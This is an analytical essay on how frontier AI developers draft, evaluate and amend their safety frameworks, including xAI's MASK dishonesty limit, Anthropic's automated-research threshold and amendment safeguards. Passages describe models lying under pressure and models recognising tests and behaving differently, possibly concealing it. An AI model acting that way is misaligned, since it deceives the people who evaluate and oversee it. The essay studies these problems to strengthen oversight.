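In late 2026 the leading companies began to discuss the coordination that Anthropic had considered unlikely. In September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for coordination to pace frontier development.

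In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that they would help competitors, a drawback he thought worth accepting.

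On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to prove their safeguards adequate before passing each one. They did not specify the first limit or what a company would have to do to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They also accepted Anthropic's premise that a company holding back alone can lose ground.

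Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not capture abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning in the second stage of training, and companies could game it. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

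A numerical limit is appealing when leaders dismiss the risks, because a number is harder to dispute than a judgment that a model is dangerous. But these leaders could stop just short of the limit and make the model more capable through reinforcement learning. They could also declare the company's monitoring good enough to proceed, unless someone else had to agree.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures of progress. If rivals did the same, companies would no longer have to guess at one another's conduct.

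### Writing the promise

A designer can combine a small unconditional promise with a more ambitious one that depends on rivals. Larkfield's framework might contain these terms:

- **Condition.** Larkfield will delay a model that crosses a threshold until the planned safeguards are ready. It may relax a planned safeguard only if an independent evaluator, named in advance, confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection.
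- **Minimum duties.** Whatever competitors do, Larkfield will test every major model, publish the results by the day of release, and maintain the safeguards already in force.
- **Public statement.** Before relaxing a safeguard, Larkfield will publish the competitor's name, the evaluator's findings and a description of the change. The permission expires after 90 days unless the evaluator confirms the findings again.

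The condition requires Larkfield to wait if the evaluator can't tell what the rival has done. This prevents a leader who dismisses the risks from benefiting from the uncertainty, but it could also let a secretive rival advance while Larkfield waits. The evaluator can reduce that problem by testing the rival's public model, although this reveals little about models the rival uses only internally.

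A company has to be able to meet its minimum duties even if no rival adopts them, or the collective-action argument will apply to those duties too. Testing and publishing results burden a company much less than an indefinite pause would. Williams and Freund suggest other unconditional duties that Anthropic could have added, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

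The public statement only has to contain factual claims about a named competitor, so a company can issue it without admitting that AI is dangerous. The competitor has the knowledge and the motive to dispute any claims that are wrong.

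## Writing thresholds and duties that resist convenient readings

Larkfield's chief executive was able to release two dangerous models without changing the framework because its wording allowed convenient readings. Better drafting can rule out some of those readings. The main choice is between rules and standards, which legal theorists have debated for decades.

### Rules and standards

A rule fixes the answer in advance, while a standard leaves it to someone's judgment. "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often.

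Rules also give bad results in cases their authors did not foresee. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near a railway crossing must stop and get out to look. Seven years later Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was climbing back in. The Court went back to letting juries decide whether the driver had been reasonably careful.

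Open-ended standards work in court because jurors have no stake in the answer. In a company, the executive who wants to release a model often also decides whether its safeguards are "adequate", so the person the standard should restrain decides what it means. A leader who dismisses the risks can apply such a standard in good faith and still conclude that nothing needs doing.

A rule is harder to get around. A leader has to find a case that the words don't cover, arrange the facts so that the rule doesn't apply, or break it, which outsiders can often detect. But a leader can obey a badly aimed rule to the letter without making anyone safer.

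### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Elon Musk's company xAI wrote one of the few numerical limits in any framework. Its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark of 1,000 questions (xAI, 2025). Testers put the model under pressure to lie, ask separately what it believes, and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

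Six days later, xAI published a score of 71.9% for a new coding model. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that xAI justified this on the grounds that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is less direct and never mentions the threshold. It says the score raises no serious concern for now because xAI doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Yet it also acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat, and gives this as the reason for running the usual tests.

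xAI's framework had no exception for coding models when xAI needed one. One can argue that it should have had one, although Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own.

The limit did make the breach easy to detect, because anyone could compare the two published numbers. If xAI had promised "acceptable honesty" instead, nobody could have shown a breach. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out the breach, and The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) reported it the following month.

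Later models show how much a score depends on what the company chooses to test.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27%, on a modified test |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | No result |

Grok 4 Fast meets the limit only when the user lets it reason before answering. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), a short instruction to be truthful lowers the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, so the version without reasoning fails even with the instruction. The card is also inconsistent about whether users got that protection. xAI writes in one place that it had implemented an honesty instruction, and in another that the deployed model had none.

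xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK but doesn't explain the modification, so a reader can't tell how the score relates to the original limit. It gives no score for the version of Grok 4.20 that uses several agents at once, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions.

xAI repeated the limit unchanged in December 2025, four months after exceeding it. By June 2026 the limit had gone. In the new framework, xAI (2026) bases its final decision partly on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company had replaced a rule it had broken with a standard that would be very hard to break.

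The lost rule was flawed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the weeks after xAI published the limit, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. A model that lied on 49% of the questions would also have passed. A drafter therefore has to choose a quantity that both tracks the danger and can be checked by outsiders.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

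Finding such a quantity is difficult even for drafters who want the threshold to work. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate AI research, because faster research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. It revised the definition three times in 2026, first in the February rewrite and then in April and July.

Under the July text, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or that AI progress shows a "dramatic acceleration." To meet the second condition, progress must be at least double both the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI and the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

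Even the word "double" needed a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these make training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 2 × 9 = 18.

Anthropic made the July change after a discussion about what should happen if AI tools greatly speed up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a shortage of new ideas would cut progress to 40% of its old pace, but AI tools multiply that by 2.5. Progress then continues at its old pace (0.4 × 2.5 = 1). Research is more than twice as fast as it would be without AI, but under the new text the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose this because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. The choice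 is defensible, though a company in this position would owe most of its progress to its own models. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument continued after the wording changed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

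METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

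When the threshold is 2 and the estimate runs from 1.3 to 3, somebody has to choose a figure within that range to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. The rule then works like a standard, because applying it takes judgment. Anthropic chose not to declare the threshold crossed when it released Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The choice matters because Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if it concludes that a model covered by the report has crossed this threshold. Some of its promises about competitors also depend on that conclusion. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" under the old version to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, although Karnofsky doesn't believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

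In its policy, Anthropic suggests partly solving this by adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder versions of the safeguards. One candidate is the share of a company's code changes that its own models write, which xAI has listed among the figures it may track. This share is only a loose measure of how much research is accelerating, but the company can count it every week. A drafter could, for example, require an outside review when it exceeds 90%.

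### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company tests twenty models and finds that twelve are safe and two are dangerous, with unclear results for the other six. Two models get stronger safeguards if the safety team has to prove danger, but eight do if the product team has to prove safety.

Larkfield's framework didn't assign the burden of proof, so the successor could place it on anyone who wanted safeguards. OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, acting because it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic had written a similar rule into version 2.0 of its policy, which required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under the July 2026 text on automated research, the threshold instead applies only if Anthropic determines that a model has crossed it.

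Requiring proof of safety delays some harmless models, and it achieves little if management also judges the proof. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support that claim. A dismissive leader would accept a much weaker case, so the framework should state what evidence is enough or name an outside evaluator to decide.

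The framework also needs a rule for missing evidence. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes how xAI released its latest model in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. If only a bad result can stop a release, the easiest way for a developer to pass is to skip the test. The framework should therefore treat a model with no valid result as having crossed the threshold. Under this rule, the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 would have needed either a suitable test or stronger safeguards.

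This default also covers conditions that nobody can measure. In February 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, which it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a robust test that OpenAI did not have, so a leader who wanted to avoid them would have had a reason not to develop one.

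Old results cause a similar problem. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that Google had done further tests. A framework can prevent this dispute by accepting a result only for the exact version tested and only for a set number of days.

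### Dates, named tests and amounts

A deadline is among the easiest duties to check. In its first draft framework, dated 10 February 2025, xAI promised an updated version within three months. The update took six, and anyone could see that it was late. The same draft covered only future models "not currently in development", which excluded everything xAI was then building, but a reader could easily miss that phrase.

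Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which anyone can check against a calendar. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but the 30 days never start if a leader doesn't make that determination. This deadline would be safer if it ran from an event that the company can't avoid recording, such as the end of a training run or the first use of a model by staff.

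Naming the tests in the framework stops a leader from choosing easier ones later. Anthropic moved away from this in 2024, arguing that predefined tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Those are good reasons not to rely on a fixed list alone. A drafter can keep the list as a minimum that researchers may add to but nobody may go below. To replace a listed test, the company would run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both scores. Under such a rule, readers could have compared xAI's modified MASK with the original.

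Duties to provide resources need the same treatment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the allocation of "sufficient resources", a standard that a dismissive leader could satisfy by providing almost nothing. An earlier version of the policy specified 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, but Anthropic removed that figure in 2024 because specific methods can become outdated.

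An amount is easier to check, but only if its terms are clear. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said OpenAI had never provided the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

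The pledge contained a number, but outsiders could not check it for ten months, and they learned of the shortfall only because people left the company and talked. The wording was also ambiguous. If the company had 1,000 chips on the day of the pledge, the pledge could have meant 200 chips for the full four years, or the equivalent of 200 chips for one year spread over four, which averages 50. If the company later owned 10,000 chips, the team's share would be 2% on the first reading and 0.5% on the second.

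A better clause would give the safety team a percentage of the computing power the company uses each quarter, let the head of the team decide how to use it, and require the finance department to publish the figure. If the company fell short, it couldn't start its next large training run until it had made up the difference. A safety team may not be able to make good use of a fifth of a rapidly growing supply, and a smaller share that the company actually provides is more useful than a larger one that it doesn't.

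### Triggers that need no approval

Many provisions take effect only "if we determine" that something has happened, which gives management a veto over the safeguard. A drafter can search the text for those words and ask each time what happens if the chief executive never decides.

With an automatic trigger, stronger safeguards start on a stated day if a score passes the limit or a report is overdue, and they stay in place until someone records a decision to remove them. A dismissive leader can then no longer avoid the safeguards by doing nothing, and has to act against the framework to remove them.

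Where a decision does need judgment, the framework can let any one of several people or bodies trigger the duty. Under Anthropic's framework, a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is, so the chief executive alone can't prevent that finding. The finding makes external review compulsory only if Anthropic has also concluded that a model covered by the report crosses the automated-research threshold. But the Trust can require a review at any time, whatever Anthropic has concluded.

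Automatic triggers sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer whose model harmlessly crosses a threshold to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would rather companies honoured the threshold anyway. Doing so wastes some effort, but otherwise management decides which crossings count.

### How many times to run a test

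A rule that names a test and a limit can still fail if it doesn't say how many times the company may run the test. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 70% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time, and that the result of one run doesn't affect the chances in another.

In this example, each run of a test independently flags a dangerous model 70% of the time and a safe model 5% of the time. If management may run the test five times and report the best result, a dangerous model fails only when all five runs flag it. The chance of that is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the model passes about 83% of the time. If any flag triggers safeguards, a dangerous model passes only when all five runs miss it. The chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. However, this rule also wrongly flags a safe model about 23% of the time, because the chance of five runs without a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

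| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 5% |
| Five runs, best result counts | 83% | Almost never |
| Five runs, any flag counts | 0.24% | 23% |
| Five runs, two flags needed | 3.1% | 2.3% |

Requiring two flags out of five beats a single run on both counts, and it may be the best choice when safeguards are expensive. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, the strict rule is probably worth its false alarms, especially if a flag leads to stronger safeguards and further testing rather than a ban.

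The framework also has to fix the number of runs in advance and require the company to record every one. If the company ran the test ten times and reported only the best result, the dangerous model would pass 97% of the time. A chief executive who believes the model is safe may not see this as cheating, since they would take each flag for a false alarm and think of another run as a way to correct it.

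### Gaming, obsolete tests and models that recognise tests

Real runs are rarely independent, because a test that misses a danger once may miss it for the same reason every time. For example, the model might recognise the test and behave differently. If one dangerous model in five does this on every run and the rest behave as before, about 20% of dangerous models will pass even under the strict rule, and more runs of the same test would hardly help. The company needs different kinds of tests, such as question sets, trials with human novices and realistic simulated tasks.

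xAI acknowledges in its 2025 frameworks that a model may change its behaviour if it can recognise a testing environment. In the alignment audits of Grok 4.20, the model remarked that it was being tested in 9% of cases. xAI notes that it may also have been aware of the test without mentioning it. Anthropic likewise lists among the limitations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that such awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. A framework could treat a reassuring result as missing if the model showed signs of recognising the test in more than a stated share of runs. That would still not catch a model that recognises the test and conceals it.

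A company can also game the tests by training a model on questions like those in a public benchmark, or by testing the product in its most favourable setting, as the two scores for Grok 4 Fast show. This would be harder if the framework required the company to test every configuration it offers to customers and count the worst score, and required an outside evaluator to keep part of the question set secret.

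Tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models score so high on a saturated test that it no longer distinguishes between them. Such a test can't show that a model is below a threshold, so under a rule that requires proof of safety, the stronger safeguards apply until the company finds a harder test. Without that rule, a dismissive leader could drop the test as obsolete without replacing it.

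### Larkfield's framework, redrafted

Larkfield's founder could have used these choices to close the gaps that the successor exploited.

| What the successor did | Wording that would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Demanded proof that the April model was dangerous | Heightened safeguards apply to every major model unless all the named tests show that it is below the threshold |
| Dropped the trials with human novices | A model without a result from each named test, obtained on the release version within the past 90 days, counts as over the threshold |
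| Left two testing posts empty | The testing team has at least eight full-time researchers; while it has fewer, its results can't clear a model |
| Published a late report without the test details | No model goes on sale until Larkfield has published its report, which lists every run of every test |

Under this wording, the April model would have required heightened safeguards because its results were inconclusive. The chief executive could still have released it without them, but employees and outsiders could have verified that this broke the rule.

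The new text has weaknesses of its own. Larkfield could hire eight researchers who don't know how to draw out a model's abilities, and the 90-day limit might force a careful team to repeat tests without learning anything new. The chief executive could also amend the clauses before the next release.

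## Making the framework hard to weaken quietly

The simplest way to defeat a framework is to amend it. If Larkfield's chief executive can change the text one day and release a model the next without breaking any rule, the tighter wording achieves nothing. The amendment clause therefore needs at least as much care as the thresholds.

### Who holds the rope

The political theorist Jon Elster gave the standard account of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. On Elster's definition, people bind themselves when they act now to make a later decision more likely by setting up some cause outside their own minds. A smoker can do this by throwing away the cigarettes, but not merely by resolving to quit. Telling friends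 about quitting is a weaker form of self-binding, because the smoker can still smoke but will face sarcastic remarks. Elster thought this weaker method was usually more practical.

Elster (2000) writes in *Preface and Acknowledgments* that in 1979 he came close to saying that constitutions bind a whole society in the way Ulysses bound himself. He changed his mind partly because his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, remarked that politicians never want to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and adds that Ulysses also constrained others by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

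Seip's remark fits safety frameworks fairly well. Larkfield's founder gives up little by requiring tests they would have run anyway. But the requirement restrains the successor, who never agreed to it and might ask what right a retired founder has to give orders. Thomas Jefferson made a similar complaint about constitutions in 1789, when he wrote that the earth belongs to the living.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem this is fairly easy, because everyone knows beforehand what the Sirens' song does to people. Larkfield's staff don't have that kind of knowledge. A successor who wants to drop a test may be wrong about the danger, or may have noticed that the test is useless. Requiring a delay and a second opinion before any amendment allows for both possibilities, whereas banning amendments makes sense only if the founder was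 right about everything.

An older and more basic objection is that whoever can make a rule can repeal it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), that a sovereign is not subject to its own laws because it can repeal any that trouble it: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." A company whose management can rewrite its own framework is in the same position.

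But Hobbes's argument depends on the word "onely". Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza's observation that the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him. Spinoza thought a king's ministers could obey in the same way, by refusing any command that broke the state's fundamental laws. In both cases, the person who is bound needs someone else's cooperation to get free.

*Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could make powerful people in a political community put up with rules that obstruct them. Elster came to doubt that a society can bind itself in this way, because almost nothing outside it can hold it to its word. A company is better placed because it deals with trustees, regulators, evaluators and customers, and can give one of them the right to refuse changes to its framework.

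A company's promises bind it only to the extent that another party must consent, not just be consulted, before the company can loosen them. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can veto management's choice of external reviewer, but it cannot veto an amendment that removes this power. It can influence amendments only indirectly, through its right to elect a majority of the board.

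### The devices and how a leader gets round them

A framework can require consent from the board or an outside body before the company changes it. A chief executive with a friendly board can get its approval in an afternoon. Consent from an outside body protects more but is slower, and the outsiders may block a sensible correction that they don't understand. A leader can evade either requirement by moving a promise into a document that the consent rule doesn't cover. Zhu found that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments on security audits from its main policy and kept them only in a separate compliance document, a change that Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention. The consent rule should therefore apply to each promise wherever the company puts it.

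**Supermajorities.** Suppose a board has seven directors and each is as likely to support an amendment as to oppose it. A simple majority will approve it half the time, but requiring five votes lowers the chance to about 23%. The same rule lets three directors block a correction that the other four want. The calculation assumes that directors vote independently. If the chief executive chose all seven for their scepticism about the risks, they will probably vote together, and the higher threshold will make no difference.

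A notice period requires the company to publish an amendment some time before it takes effect. Anthropic only has to publish a new version "prior to or on" its effective date, so it doesn't have to give any advance notice. A 90-day notice period would give employees, trustees and customers time to object, but would also delay corrections by three months.

A patient leader can get around the delay by announcing a weaker rule long before the model it is meant for, or by keeping several announced amendments in reserve. Larkfield could cancel any amendment it does not adopt within 30 days after the notice period ends. It could also apply the old text to every model whose training began before the notice.

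**Delaying only weakenings.** A company can let changes that strengthen its framework take effect immediately and delay only those that weaken it. But people hesitate to add a safeguard that may be hard to remove. Larkfield could reduce that hesitation by letting researchers introduce a safeguard as a trial with a stated end date. The main way to evade the delay is to describe a weakening as something else.

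**Expiry dates.** An expiry date on an exemption helps protect the framework, because the stricter rule returns unless somebody renews the exemption. If the framework itself had an expiry date, a dismissive leader could wait for it to lapse. Renewing exemptions takes work and can become a formality, particularly if the people who granted an exemption also renew it. California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and that review would be a natural time to reconsider exemptions.

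**A published redline** takes little work to produce and makes it very difficult to leave a change undisclosed, but it doesn't show which edits matter. According to Zhu, the redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 has 15 marked passages. Six are editorial, and the other nine produce the five material changes. For two of those five, Anthropic published nothing stating whether the commitment became stronger or weaker.

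A company can also avoid publishing a redline by changing its framework without declaring a new version. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with another file also labeled version 1.1, and deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers. The framework no longer seems to cover models that only match existing ones. The duty to publish a redline should therefore apply whenever the file changes, and an outside archive should keep every copy.

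Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. This takes more effort than a redline because somebody has to decide what each edit does. The list and the redline work best together, because management can still call a weakening a clarification, but that is a specific claim that readers can use the redline to disprove.

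Most of these devices work like the smoker's announcement to friends that he is quitting. They leave the leader free to weaken the framework but make it harder to do so unnoticed. Only requiring someone else's consent prevents the leader from weakening it alone.

### What the law requires on revision

California and the European Union both regulate how developers revise their frameworks, California through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table's details of the Code's revision rule and the proposal in its last column come from Zhu.

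| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Zhu's listing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must supply | The modified framework and a justification | The updated framework and a changelog saying how and why it changed | Every material change, with its direction |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office | Readers who can check it against the text |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | None specified |
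| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months | None |

Neither California's rules nor the EU's give anyone time to object before a framework change takes effect. In California, a developer could amend its framework on 1 March, release a model on 5 March, and publish the new text with its reasons on 31 March. The company would have to be careful what it said in between, because the statute forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The EU's deadline is shorter, but the update goes to a regulator. For publication, the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes only a commitment to publish summarised versions of frameworks "as necessary".

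The larger weakness is that a company can explain a revision without saying what changed. Microsoft used to promise an explicit discussion of improvements to its framework every six months, and its 2026 version promises one at least every twelve. Zhu quotes the changelog entry, "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which gives a reason but omits the fact that the interval doubled. When Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from its threshold for accelerated AI research, it announced that the revision had "sharpened" its capability levels.

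Meta did better in 2026, when its changelog recorded that the measure for its High threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anyone reading that entry can see what the company gave up. A duty to list changes would require a similar entry for every material change. Microsoft's might record that the framework is now reviewed at least every twelve months instead of every six, and label the change as weaker.

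A leader who dismisses the risks would find it easy to justify weakening a rule, because they sincerely believe the rule was excessive. Listing whether a change weakens or strengthens the framework doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the risk. Someone who thinks a test is pointless can still acknowledge that running it half as often is a weaker commitment.

### A 90-day notice period applied to Anthropic

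Anthropic put five new versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. If a 90-day waiting period had applied and the publication dates had stayed the same, no version could have taken effect until 90 days after it was published.

| Version | Published | Takes effect after 90 days | Amendments pending on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
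| 3.0 | 24 February | 25 May | 1 |
| 3.1 | 2 April | 1 July | 2 |
| 3.2 | 29 April | 28 July | 3 |
| 3.3 | 26 May | 24 August | 3 |
| 3.4 | 8 July | 6 October | 3 |

Three amendments would have been pending for most of the time between late April and late July. Version 3.1 would have amended a text that was still 53 days from taking effect. On 1 June, an employee who wanted to know the rules for September would have had to read the version in force and three sets of changes. The notice period would also have delayed a protection, because the Trust would have gained its powers over external review on 28 July instead of 29 April.

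Applying the wait only to changes that weaken the framework removes most of this backlog. Version 3.2 takes effect immediately because it gives the Trust more power. At least the part of Version 3.0 that removed the duty to pause is subject to the wait. The other three versions are harder to classify.

Anthropic presented version 3.1 mainly as a clarification, but four of the five material changes Zhu found in it weakened the framework. Anthropic's note on version 3.3 leaves open whether the new weapons threshold is stricter or looser.

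Version 3.4 strengthens the framework by requiring Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report. But it guarantees the unredacted report only to at least 200 employees, while the previous version promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share that widely. That may well be right, but fewer people will be in a position to object.

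If the three-month delay applies only to the obvious weakenings (the removal of the pause in version 3.0 and the smaller audience in version 3.4), at most one amendment is pending at any time. If it also applies to versions 3.1 and 3.3, at most two are. Either number is manageable. But a change's label determines whether it takes effect immediately or after the delay, so a leader in a hurry has a strong reason to call every change a clarification.

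Changes that strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another are common, and they are the easiest to mislabel. Zhu found 54 of them among 306 traced changes and counted them all as weakenings. A framework can do the same. If the company can separate the two parts, the stronger part should take effect at once and the weaker part should wait. The duty to disclose redactions, which Anthropic's previous Risk Report already met, would then have applied from 8 July, and the guaranteed audience would have shrunk on 6 October.

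Some changes can't be split, because the company offers the new duty in exchange for dropping the old one. Version 3.0 arguably made such an exchange when it introduced Risk Reports and removed the pause. Splitting it would have left Anthropic with both duties for 90 days, and a less willing company might have withheld the reports until the pause was gone. In such cases the whole change should wait, unless the outside body whose consent the company needs agrees that the framework is stronger overall. Management can propose classifying the change as a strengthening but shouldn't have the final say.

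### Why some rules should stay easy to change

The strongest argument against all these devices is that the first drafts of frameworks contained mistakes. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could replicate themselves and adapt without human help, and required stronger safeguards once a model reached it. A year later it concluded that abilities at that level did not require those safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. It also stopped specifying detailed lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". Tests need revising too, since they become outdated even faster than thresholds.

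A company that can't correct a rule it knows to be wrong will probably ignore it. Its staff then learn that breaches are normal, and may pay less attention when somebody breaks a rule that matters. A few absurd provisions also make it easier for a dismissive leader to ridicule the whole framework. Elster saw a similar difficulty with constitutions, where a procedure for escaping a disastrous rule also lets people escape a useful one.

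This argument is persuasive for technical content but much weaker for everything else. A discovery about biology or machine learning can show that a threshold is in the wrong place. It is hard to think of a discovery that would show that the company should publish its results later, or that only the chief executive should be able to delay a release. For each provision, a drafter can ask what new knowledge could prove it wrong, and entrench the provision if very little could.

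For Larkfield, the result might look like this:

| Provision | How Larkfield changes it |
|---|---|
| The amendment clause, including notice and listing | Outside consent and 90 days' notice |
| The duty to publish test results by the day of release | Outside consent and 90 days' notice |
| Who can approve, delay or stop a release | Outside consent and 90 days' notice |
| Capability thresholds | At once if stricter; 90 days' notice if looser |
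| Specific tests | The head of testing decides, after running the old and new tests on the same model and publishing both scores |

This scheme gives thresholds intermediate protection because they are often wrong and also tempting to move. The company can loosen one without outside consent, which is a risk under a dismissive leader, but it has to announce the change three months ahead and label it as weaker. A more cautious drafter could require consent here too, though some corrections would then take longer.

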